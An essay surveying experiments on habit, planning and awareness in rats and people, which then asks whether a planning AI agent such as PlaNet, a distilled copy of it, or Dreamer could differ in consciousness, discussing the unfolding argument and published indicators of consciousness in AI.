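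Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, propose testing whether active looking affects what people become aware of. They use motion-induced blindness, in which an object that is still in view disappears from awareness when a pattern moves around it. In the active condition, people look toward the object after it disappears and report when it comes back. In the passive condition, they keep their gaze still while the display moves to reproduce the shifts that eye tracking recorded in the active trials. A difference between the conditions would suggest that directing one's gaze affects awareness beyond changing what reaches the eye. It wouldn't show that the person has to plan the movement, since people in the active condition look toward the object because they have been instructed to, and may soon do so by habit.

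## What do people and animals show about habit, planning and awareness?

The commuter's two drives suggest that habits run without consciousness and that planning needs it. Solms's view of practice depends on something like the first claim, and Friston's view of planning on something like the second. Psychologists have studied habit and planning for decades, but they have mostly measured what controls an action, not what the person or animal is aware of. These could differ, since a person or animal could fail to notice an action that depends on a plan, or vividly feel a habitual one.

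### Testing for habit

A hungry rat might press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or only because it has learned to press in that box. The standard test is outcome devaluation, which Friston and colleagues simulated with their artificial rat. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains how the test works with real rats. The experimenter lets a trained rat eat its fill of the food, or makes it feel sick after eating it, and then returns it to the lever. No food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. Moderately trained rats press less than rats that still want the food. Extensively trained rats keep pressing, and psychologists call this behavior a habit.

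*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) describes a second test, in which the experimenter changes whether the action produces the reward. Both tests show whether an action depends on its present consequences. They don't show whether the animal feels anything as it acts, since a rat that presses a lever for pellets it no longer wants may still feel the lever.

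Practice doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) discusses rats that could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another. Even after extensive training, these rats still worked less for a food once it had been devalued. Putting the head into the food tray, the last action before the reward, also stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, though the evidence for this is thinner.

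Brain damage can also disrupt one kind of control and leave the other intact. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, do not form the lever-pressing habit, however long they train. Rats with damage to certain prefrontal areas act out of habit after only moderate training.

### Control by the more certain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan explain these findings with a model that has two controllers. One searches a tree of possible futures, as a planning agent does. The other stores a single value for each action in each situation, without any record of what the action leads to, so devaluing the food doesn't change it. Each controller estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the more certain one wins:

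$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_{\text{tree}}(s,a) & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{tree}}(s,a) < \mathrm{Var}_{\text{cache}}(s,a)\\[2pt] \bar{Q}_{\text{cache}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is a controller's average estimate and $\mathrm{Var}$ is its variance. Early in training, the tree's estimates are more certain because one new experience changes them for every situation that could lead to the one experienced. In the cache, the effect of that experience spreads back only one situation at a time. With practice, the cache's estimates become as certain as the tree's. The tree has a lasting disadvantage because, under the model's assumptions, every step of search adds some error.

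Suppose that after long training the cache has a variance of 0.010 for both actions. The tree has a variance of 0.007, plus 0.002 for each step it searches. Reaching into the food tray is one step from the reward, so the tree's variance is 0.009 and it keeps control. Pressing the lever is two steps away, so the tree's variance is 0.011 and the cache takes control. If the rat has two levers and two foods to learn about, it has less experience of each, which raises the cache's variance more than the tree's, and the tree can keep control. Simulations with the full model reproduced all three patterns.

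The two controllers run at the same time, and Daw, Niv and Dayan expect brain areas that belong to the losing controller to keep representing the choice it would have made. A rat acting from habit might therefore still be looking ahead, with no effect on what it does. Similarly, the planner in Tschantz and colleagues' artificial agent kept simulating futures that hardly changed the agent's actions. If the brain works this way, finding that a habit controls an action doesn't establish that planning has stopped.

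Later work suggests that the habitual and planning systems also work together. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, note evidence that the two are more intertwined than they would be if they only competed for control. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum*, people doing a three-step task planned part of the way and used habitual values for the rest, and they planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure. MuZero and TD-MPC2 combine planning with learned values in much the same way. A single human choice can therefore be partly planned and partly habitual, which makes it hard to say which part should be conscious.

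### Habits are hard to produce in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have found that longer training makes people's actions less sensitive to a drop in a reward's value, as others had found in rats. They trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and some for three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. This affected key pressing less in the three-day group. Brain scans showed that activity in the posterior putamen, part of the striatum, rose with practice.

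De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training produces habits in people, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks. Some had two training trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for the other wrist, and the amount of training made no significant difference.

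Results were no better when loud noises replaced shocks, with up to 96 trials per signal, or in a computer game in which 43 people saw some pictures 32 times and others 160 times. Two of the five attempts were replications of Tricomi's experiment. In the second replication, the one-day group pressed about 2,100 times in training and the three-day group about 11,400 times, but the groups were equally sensitive to devaluation.

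The 51 participants in that last experiment also rated how automatic their pressing had felt. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Their behavior was no less goal-directed, so an action can come to feel more automatic while its consequences still control it. The evidence is slight, because the groups differed clearly on only one of the four questions.

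Every participant in the shock experiment could say afterward which signal had gone with which shock and pedal. On average, they were over 80 percent confident that the signal for the disconnected wrist had become harmless, yet some still pressed the pedal in response to it. They may have pressed out of habit or just in case, but probably not because they didn't know what the pedal was for.

Researchers have since had more success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that people who trained for longer on a game-like phone app became less sensitive to devaluation. More engaged players tended to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The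 researchers had to exclude about half the participants in the first version and about 30 percent in a revised version.

So people can form habits in the laboratory, but repetition alone often isn't enough. A failed devaluation test is also ambiguous because, as de Wit and colleagues point out, someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or a weak ability to act on her goals. They think the second explanation fits people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often fail such tests.

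### One trial of the two-step task

Researchers can also look for planning in how people learn from each reward. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave 17 people 201 trials of a game with two choices per trial. Players first choose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a red screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen otherwise, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, which pay out money with probabilities that drift slowly during the game.

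Suppose a player picks A, lands on the blue screen, which rarely follows A, then chooses a symbol there and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again because that choice was rewarded, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to pick B, because B usually leads to the blue screen and the win raised that screen's estimated value.

Suppose every value starts at 0.50, and a win raises the relevant value to 0.60 while a loss lowers it to 0.40. After the win on the blue screen, the model-based value of B is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57, and that of A is 0.53. The model-free values are 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B.

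| What happened after choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Model-based values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| usual screen, win | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.57 and 0.53 |
| unlikely screen, win | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.53 and 0.57 |
| usual screen, no win | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.43 and 0.47 |
| unlikely screen, no win | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.47 and 0.43 |

The two learners differ only after an unlikely screen, so researchers can use those trials to tell which strategy a player is using. Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies. The model that best fitted the choices combined the two sets of values, with a median weight of 61 percent on the model-free values and 39 percent on the model-based ones. With those weights, the player in the example would still lean toward A, by 0.57 to 0.53.

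In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum likewise reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, and the model-based share was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. The researchers had expected activity there to follow model-free predictions alone, because many studies had linked that region to simple reward learning.

Many studies have replicated the mixed pattern. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* cites more than a dozen in which a combined model explained people's choices best. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found the same pattern in people with alcohol use disorder, whose average model-based weight was 0.63.

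It is less clear that the model-free part measures habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who were more model-based in this task also adjusted better to devaluation, but model-free learning did not predict how well they adjusted. An exploratory analysis in the phone-app study even linked model-free learning to goal-directed behavior. A person who repeats a choice because it was just rewarded may be deliberately following a simple rule.

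### Planning while doing something else

If planning needs conscious attention, occupying a person's attention should disrupt it. In 2013, Otto and colleagues gave people a two-step task and, on some trials, a second task that taxed working memory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants relied on both the model-based and model-free systems when they could concentrate, but relied more on the model-free system when they also had to do the second task.

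This is some of the better evidence for a link between planning and awareness, since working memory holds the information people reason about and report. But the link is indirect, because participants doing two things at once were still conscious of the symbols and of choosing between them. Memory load also affects more than planning. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* (2023), it made people learn more slowly and choose more randomly. Held (2025) lists stress, time and reward size among the other things that shift the balance between the two strategies.

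The effect of a second task can also disappear with practice. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, showed players two numbers above the symbols and later asked which had been larger in size or in value. Among 22 people new to the game, this second task lowered the model-based weight by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another 23 people played for two days without the second task. When it was added on the third day, it made no significant difference to their model-based weight. In the group that had practiced with the second task from the start, the model-based weight during that task rose by 0.32 over the three days.

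*No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019) appears to conflict with the findings of Economides and colleagues. Its participants completed 1,005 trials, compared with 768 in the earlier study, and their balance between the two strategies hardly changed. However, they trained over five days separated by a week, and without a second task. Economides and colleagues had also seen only a moderate change when people could concentrate. The 2019 study therefore casts doubt on how much training changes ordinary choices, but it didn't test whether training protects planning from distraction.

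Economides and colleagues offer several explanations for that protection. Practice may move the calculation to other brain areas. Earlier imaging had found that training on demanding tasks shifts activity from prefrontal to parietal and striatal regions. Practice might also make supporting processes, such as recognizing the symbols, more efficient and so leave more capacity for planning.

Their third suggestion is that trained players do the calculation at the end of a trial, when they see the result, and store the updated values for the next choice. In an artificial agent, this would be called background planning. The player's choices would look planned in the data, but she would only be recalling a value when she made them. Since Economides and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart, their experiment doesn't show whether people plan automatically when they choose or have already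 planned by then.

Participants in these experiments did not have to report whether they experienced themselves planning. The results suggest that planning may not always need undivided attention, but attention and experience may not be the same thing. The brain scans do not settle the question either, because a shift of activity between regions would show a loss of experience only if researchers already knew which regions produce experience.

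### Control triggered by unseen signals

To test awareness more directly, experimenters can hide a signal from a person and check whether it still affects what she does. They show the signal very briefly, then cover it with another image, a technique called masking.

*Consciousness and cognitive control* (2012) describes an experiment by van Gaal and colleagues in which people had to respond quickly to a picture but hold back if a stop signal followed. Sometimes masking made the stop signal invisible. People still occasionally stopped, and they responded more slowly when they didn't. In a second experiment, people who stopped more efficiently after masked signals had a larger brain response to those signals.

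Van Gaal and colleagues also built a version in which a cue to respond or hold back comes before the target. *Social exclusion modulates priorities of attention allocation in cognitive control* explains that the cue lasts 233 milliseconds and the mask 17 in the visible condition. The hidden condition swaps the two durations. People responded more slowly after a hidden cue to hold back than after a hidden cue to respond.

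*The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* (2011) tested whether these effects could be simple reflexes that people learned while practicing with visible signals. The response that the cue called for changed from trial to trial, so participants had to keep updating the rule. Hidden cues to hold back still slowed people down and made them more likely to withhold a response when they were supposed to. These cues also produced weaker versions of the brain responses typical of deliberate inhibition.

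Lau and Passingham had reported a related effect in 2007, when they told people to judge either the sound or the meaning of a word. A hidden cue for the other task made people worse at the one they had been told to do. De Pisapia concluded in a 2013 editorial, *Unconscious information processing in executive control*, that evidence was accumulating against the assumption that this kind of control requires consciousness.

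The experiments undermine the idea that every step in controlling an action has to be conscious, but they show less about planning. Participants had heard the rules and consciously decided to follow them, and the hidden signal only triggered a response they had prepared. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) discusses a similar case outside masking experiments, in which people decide in advance to do a certain action if they see a certain thing. A deliberate decision can thus set up a reaction that later happens without further deliberation. A test of unconscious planning would require a person to work out the consequences of several new actions using information she never consciously saw, and none of these experiments included such a task.

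### A rat's route before it sets off

The clearest recordings of an animal apparently looking ahead come from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, which each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 of these cells at once in each of four rats. The rats searched for liquid chocolate in a square arena, two meters on a side, with 36 small wells. The chocolate alternated between a "home" well, which changed only from day to day, and a well the rat couldn't predict.

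When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in rapid sequence, as though it were running along a path. The researchers found 2,028 of these sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and traced paths 40 centimeters to 2 meters long. Sequences that began away from home ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken.

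This was true even in the first 19 trials of each day, when the rat had never traveled from that starting point to that day's home well. The sequences are therefore hard to explain as stored memories of whole journeys. When the rat was about to go somewhere else, the sequences followed that route instead and represented the home well less.

Newer work supports parts of this account. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* examined place-cell sequences in resting rats for a path they had seen baited with food but had not yet explored. In people, *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* (2023) found that hippocampal activity during planning carried information about particular sequences leading to a goal.

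But rats may not need these sequences to find their way. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that rats could take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus. The sequences also needn't involve a deliberate search. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* describes a computer model in which they arise from a memory of the goal and the way activity spreads through the network, without any stored routes.

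Pfeiffer and Foster found that the sequences they recorded favored the path the rat went on to take, so the rat may have already chosen a route rather than been comparing several. The recordings are good evidence that something like looking ahead can happen in a tenth of a second, far faster than a person talks herself through a detour. But rats can't report whether they consciously picture a path, so the recordings leave open whether this happens unconsciously. Pennartz and colleagues, who treat goal-directed behavior as an indicator of consciousness, could take the recordings as a sign that rats are conscious.

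### Absorbed in a skill

A climber on a difficult wall may move almost automatically and yet find the experience unusually intense. This state, which psychologists call flow, is hard to reconcile with either assumption, because skilled action seems to become more automatic without fading from experience, and the climber isn't weighing distant alternatives.

In *Forgetting ourselves in flow* (2024), Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues explain flow in terms of active inference. In their account, a person in flow is highly confident about what her actions will feel like and how they will unfold. The task is demanding enough to take all her attention, leaving none for imagining other futures. They argue that this is why people in flow seem to lose themselves. Someone planning a vacation often pictures herself on the beach, as an object in an imagined scene. A person in flow has no such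 picture and doesn't think about what kind of person she is, but she keeps a bodily sense of being the one who acts.

This is a theory about reports of flow, not an experiment, and people usually give such reports afterward. Still, the reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that experience fades as action becomes automatic. Solms could reply that the climber's situation keeps changing and that she has to adjust her confidence from one hold to the next. If so, her skill is not fully automatic in his sense, even if it feels effortless.

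The question of whether the climber's movements are "conscious" contains several questions, because she can be aware of an action and its goal without being aware of how the action was selected. She feels herself reaching for a hold and knows that she is trying to get to the top, but she may be unable to say why her left hand went to one hold and not another.

The participant who slows down after an invisible stop signal knows the goal of the task and may notice that she was slow, but she can't identify the cause. The commuter on her usual road knows that she is going home, but it is unclear whether she feels each turn. The students who pressed a pedal even though the shock had been disconnected knew what the pedal had been for, so people can act against their present goals while aware of them.

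People can't fully observe their own planning either. Someone comparing two detours can list the roads and give reasons for her choice, but she probably can't say why those two came to mind or why she stopped looking for a third. Moran, Keramati and Dolan (2021), in *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities*, found evidence that people use information about their habits when they plan. Their participants could sometimes decide how much reward each option in a game would give, and they assigned more to the options they were currently inclined to choose out of habit. The participants' choices alone can't establish whether they knew they were using this information.

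During flow, the climber's brain predicts her next few movements but considers few alternatives. Flow therefore has some temporal depth but little counterfactual depth, like Dreamer's imagined trajectories. If her experience is as intense as she reports, its intensity doesn't depend on how many futures she compares. Whyte and colleagues' weaker condition fits her better, as it fits the listener absorbed in music.

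## Could an agent's way of computing actions be evidence that it is conscious?

People can describe their experiences, but PlaNet can't report anything, and a language model may describe experiences only because it learned from people's descriptions of theirs. An agent's internal computation might be better evidence of consciousness, but only if a difference in computation can affect whether an agent is conscious even when its behavior stays the same. A planner and a network trained to copy its choices make a good test case because they can choose the same actions while computing them differently.

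### A planner and its copy

Suppose researchers let PlaNet control a robot arm for many episodes. For each latent state $s$ in the resulting dataset $\mathcal{D}$, they record the action $a^*(s)$ that its search settled on. They then train a policy network $\pi_\phi$ to make those actions probable:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\phi(a^*(s)\mid s)\big]$$

Engineers call this distillation. The copy replaces PlaNet's search with one pass through a network. MuZero's policy network and the habitual network of Fountas and colleagues are copies of this kind, but both agents also still use their planners.

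If the training goes well, the copy does nearly what PlaNet does in familiar states. Someone watching the arm stack cups couldn't tell which program was controlling it. The two programs would behave differently if the goal changed, because PlaNet could plan for the new goal but the copy would need retraining.

In the ordinary case, though, both programs move the arm in the same way. If consciousness consists in weighing possible futures, the planner might be conscious while it stacks cups, and the copy would not be. If only outward behavior matters, the two can't differ in whether they are conscious. The unfolding argument is about whether anyone could find out which view is right.

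### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, criticize theories that identify consciousness with a particular pattern of interaction among a system's parts. They call these causal structure theories. Their main examples are Lamme's recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, which both require feedback. Their argument has four premises:

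1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rely on people's reports, such as pressing a button to indicate that they saw a picture.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without measuring their internal workings.
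4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

If a feedforward system behaved exactly like a person and a theorist accepted that it was conscious, feedback would not be necessary for consciousness and the theory would be false. If the theorist denied that the system was conscious, no experiment could support the denial, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory would then be outside science.

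They give the example of a patient whose surgeon replaces the brain's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals it received before. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music, and would give the same answers as before in any hearing experiment.

The argument also works in reverse. An engineer can add a recurrent device to a feedforward network, then add layers that undo the device's effect. The network's behavior stays the same, but under integrated information theory it can now have an arbitrarily high degree of consciousness. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes this problem to the lack of any necessary link between the process that supposedly generates consciousness and what the system does.

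Doerig and colleagues also point out that both feedforward and recurrent networks have played Atari games at a superhuman level. This shows that both designs can do the task, but the argument requires two networks that choose exactly the same moves, and agents with similar scores may choose different ones.

### Ten steps or ten layers

A small calculation shows how a feedforward network can match a recurrent one. Take the person who expected a car to be 6 meters away, when it looks 10 meters away and the two estimates are equally reliable. A program can find the best estimate by starting at 6 and repeating

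$$\mu \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{4}(6 + x)$$

where $\mu$ is the current estimate and $x$ is how far away the car looks. With $x = 10$, the estimate reaches 7.998 after ten steps.

An engineer can unroll this program by building ten units in a row. Each unit applies the formula once and passes its result to the next. The network is feedforward because no signal returns to an earlier unit. It still gives the same answer as the loop for every $x$.

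There is also a shortcut. Working through the algebra for all ten steps gives

$$\mu_{10} \approx 3.003 + 0.4995\,x$$

A program that contains only this formula outputs 7.998 as well, without producing any of the estimates in between.

| Program | Units | Times each unit runs | Estimates along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 10 | 7, 7.5, 7.75 and so on |
| Unrolled network | 10 | 1 | 7, 7.5, 7.75 and so on |
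| Shortcut | 1 | 1 | none |

Unrolling keeps the intermediate steps, whereas distillation may discard them. An unrolled PlaNet would have ten blocks of layers, one for each round of search. It would still simulate 120,000 steps and compare 10,000 sequences of actions. If weighing possible futures makes a system conscious, the unrolled version is conscious whenever the original is.

Doerig and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning. They exempt predictive processing and global workspace theory from the unfolding argument because these theories require functions that a feedforward network can also perform. For example, they sketch a feedforward workspace that copies its contents from each layer to the next, so that other processes can read them at any point. The argument therefore doesn't count against theories that tie consciousness to planning. The distilled copy is a harder case for those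 theories because it may no longer plan.

### Does the argument rule out too much?

In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) object that the same reasoning would rule out the theories Doerig and colleagues want to keep. According to functionalism, a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, including how it interacts with other mental states. Two systems can therefore behave identically and have different minds. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this with Blockhead, an imaginary robot that looks up every response in an enormous table. Blockhead acts like an intelligent person, but functionalists can deny that it is intelligent, because it does no relevant thinking.

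If Blockhead replaces the feedforward network, the argument applies to any theory about internal processing. The theorist must either accept that Blockhead is conscious or make a claim that no behavioral experiment could support. A theorist who holds that consciousness requires planning faces the same choice about an ideal distilled copy of a planner. Usher and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is flawed, because accepting it would mean dismissing much of cognitive science along with the theories it was meant to exclude.

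*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) uses such substitutions to argue that language models aren't conscious. A language model with fixed weights computes a fixed function, which a network with a single hidden layer or a lookup table could also compute. The paper argues that a theory can't count the language model as conscious unless the theory specifies something important that the model has and the table lacks.

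The same substitutions would work on Dreamer and PlaNet once their weights and random numbers are fixed, so they give no reason to treat planning as better evidence of consciousness than reacting. The table never compares futures, and someone who thinks planning matters can point to that difference. But since the table behaves identically, this reply depends on the disputed claim that something besides behavior can count as evidence. According to the paper's subtitle, continual learning is necessary for consciousness. That requirement doesn't separate Dreamer from PlaNet, because both learn while they gather experience and stop learning when their designers end the training.

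### Evidence from inside the brain

Usher and colleagues propose using brain measurements and first-person experience alongside behavior, and testing theories on people before applying them to very different systems. Suppose feedback in the visual cortex occurred whenever people reported seeing a picture and never when they missed it. That would support Lamme's theory, even if an engineer could build a feedforward system that gave the same reports. Doctors can also find that an infection causes a patient's fever, even though a hot bath would raise the thermometer reading too.

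This is a good defense of brain research, but it helps less with machines. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains use feedback because it saves space and energy. Feedback could then accompany human consciousness without constituting it. The same problem arises for planning, which in people usually comes with attention and working memory. Even if people were always conscious when they planned, researchers would still have to work out which of the three mattered before applying the finding to PlaNet.

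In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that appealing to experience doesn't help integrated information theory. If consciousness can change without affecting anything measurable, then people's reports of their experience, which the theory takes as its starting point, are not reliable evidence of consciousness.

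This reply is less damaging to theories about planning, because planning does affect behavior. PlaNet and its distilled copy respond differently to a new goal, so researchers can find out which one plans, but their different responses don't show that the planner has experiences.

### How large would the copy be?

A copy that matched a planner in every possible situation might be too large to build. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a network the size of the human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources". That estimate seems too high for the method used on the car example, whose unit count grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If each step covered a millisecond, 300 milliseconds would take 300 copies of the network, and a full day would take 86 million.

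That is impractical, but Doerig and colleagues need it only to be possible, and their implant replaces just one part of the brain. A lookup table is far less practical. To cover every possible color image of 64 by 64 pixels, it would need so many rows that writing out the number would take about 29,600 digits. So when a real agent with limited memory copes well with many new situations, we can be confident that it isn't using a complete table. It could still be using a compact trained network that doesn't plan.

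*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* also notes that an unrolled copy tends to diverge from the original when someone interferes with it. In the car example, suppose a fault adds 1 to a unit's output. The loop uses its faulty unit ten times, so it ends at 9.996 instead of 7.998. If the same fault affects only the third unit of the unrolled network, the later units shrink the error and the network ends at 8.006.

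Doerig and colleagues treat brain stimulation as another input that a suitable copy could reproduce. Here, an experimenter could restore the match by damaging all ten units in the same way, but only if they knew how the network works inside. *Time consciousness* describes the contrast as one of internal organization, since both kinds of system take an input at one moment and produce an output later.

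### Checking for indicators from several theories

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues checked AI systems for conditions taken from several theories of consciousness, because researchers disagree about which theory is right. They call these conditions indicators because they claim only that a system that meets more of them is more likely to be conscious. They avoid relying on behavioral tests, since developers can train a system to imitate people even though it works very differently inside.

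"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023) lists 14 indicators of consciousness. How much each should count depends on how closely the system matches the theory behind the indicator, how strong the evidence for that theory is, and how likely it is that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The paper adopts this last view, called computational functionalism, as a working assumption. It concludes that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one.

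Butlin, Long and others set out the method more formally in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends it to theories that don't treat computation as sufficient for consciousness, including some that require a particular physical substrate.

Critics of computational functionalism object that a program only simulates the relevant inference, just as simulating a storm makes nothing wet. Wiese and Friston distinguished conscious systems from simulations of them in 2021, and Wiese argued in 2024 that the difference could lie in the pattern of cause and effect within the hardware. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes a stronger view, Anil Seth's biological naturalism, which holds that only a living system can be conscious. These objections may be right, but they apply equally to Dreamer and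 PlaNet because both run on the same kind of computer.

### Recurrence and predictive coding

One indicator requires recurrence in the parts of a system that process its inputs. Butlin and colleagues distinguish implementational recurrence, in which the same physical neurons process information repeatedly, from algorithmic recurrence, in which a program repeats an operation. The unrolled network in the car example has algorithmic recurrence because all ten units apply the same formula, but the shortcut has neither kind.

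The indicator requires only algorithmic recurrence, and Lamme told Butlin and colleagues that his theory allows this interpretation. On that interpretation, unrolling a network doesn't remove the recurrence the theory requires. But the original dilemma would still apply to a feedforward network that produced the same outputs without repeating any operation.

Dreamer and PlaNet both meet this condition through their recurrent states. Another reason Butlin and colleagues include it is that a system can't experience change or continuity unless information about the past influences its present processing.

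Another indicator is predictive coding in the parts that process inputs. Dreamer and PlaNet both lack it, because they estimate the current scene in one pass. Like recurrence, this indicator concerns perception, so it can't distinguish between the two agents.

### Agency, bodies and reasoning about outcomes

The agency indicator requires a system to learn from feedback and select outputs in pursuit of goals. Butlin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is enough to meet it, with or without a model of the environment. Dreamer and PlaNet both learn from reward, so both qualify. A system is a better candidate if it can also respond flexibly to competing goals, but neither agent has more than one goal.

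World models matter more for the embodiment indicator. A system has this indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses the model in perception or control. For example, an animal that turns its head can predict how the scene will shift, which lets it tell its own movement from movement around it.

Planning with such a model isn't enough. Butlin and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best human players, which used a model to search through possible moves but had no body or position in its environment. They note that some drones and other robots use learned models for control, but say it is uncertain whether the robots use those models in ways specific to having a body or only for planning.

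PlaNet's search therefore doesn't count as evidence that it has this indicator. However, both PlaNet and Dreamer use the last action to predict their new state before taking in the next image. They are using the model in perception, which is some reason to think both agents have the indicator. Researchers would have to check whether the agents can distinguish changes they cause from other changes.

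The indicator that comes closest to separating the two agents is from perceptual reality monitoring theory. In this theory, a perception becomes conscious when a monitoring system classifies it as a reliable signal rather than noise. The system must then pass the perception on to a general process for forming beliefs and choosing actions. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a system may count as having beliefs, for this purpose, if it chooses actions by reasoning about what they would achieve. They connect this way of choosing actions to goal-directed behavior in animals and to model-based reinforcement learning.

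PlaNet does something like this whenever it acts, while Dreamer does so only during training. But PlaNet's search is far from a general system for forming beliefs, and it has no mechanism for checking whether its perceptions are reliable. So of the 14 indicators, PlaNet has only part of one that Dreamer lacks when it acts.

Butlin and colleagues' case studies do not include Dreamer or PlaNet, so the table applies their definitions to these two agents and to the distilled copy.

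| Indicator | Dreamer | PlaNet | Distilled copy of PlaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recurrence | yes | yes | yes, if it keeps PlaNet's recurrent state |
| Predictive coding in perception | no | no | no |
| Learning from feedback to pursue goals | yes | yes | doubtful, since its policy learned by imitation |
| Using a model of its outputs' effects in perception or control | arguably | arguably | arguably, if it keeps PlaNet's state estimation |
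| Choosing by reasoning about outcomes | only in training | yes | not unless it learned to plan |

### Imitating a planner, or planning

The doubt about the copy's agency resembles one that Butlin and colleagues raise about PaLM-E, a 2023 language model that writes plans for a robot. A separate policy network turns the plans into movements. PaLM-E learned to predict human text, and the policy network learned to imitate human control of a robot. Since neither learned from success or failure, Butlin and colleagues write that the system "arguably imitates planning" instead of doing it.

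How a network learned may not determine what it computes now, though. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one learned them by copying a planner and the other by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, both perform the same computations, so a computational functionalist would find it hard to explain why only one was conscious. Training by imitation may make planning less likely, but it doesn't rule it out, because a network might learn to plan as an efficient way of reproducing a planner's choices.

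Butlin and colleagues raise a similar uncertainty about a simulated rodent that learned to run and jump by reinforcement learning. Its body could move in 38 ways, and its recurrent network could in principle have learned how its movements changed what it sensed. But it might instead have completed its four tasks by combining a few stock movements. They consider AdA, a DeepMind agent that adapts to new tasks in a virtual world, a stronger case, partly because its training requires it to predict future actions and rewards.

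In such cases, they recommend examining what the network represents. Researchers could test a distilled planner as Bush and colleagues tested the Sokoban network, by looking for a representation of a route and editing it. If the edit changed the network's next move in the expected way, that would be evidence that the network was planning. To show that it was weighing possible futures, researchers would also need to find representations of alternative routes and show that these influenced its choice.
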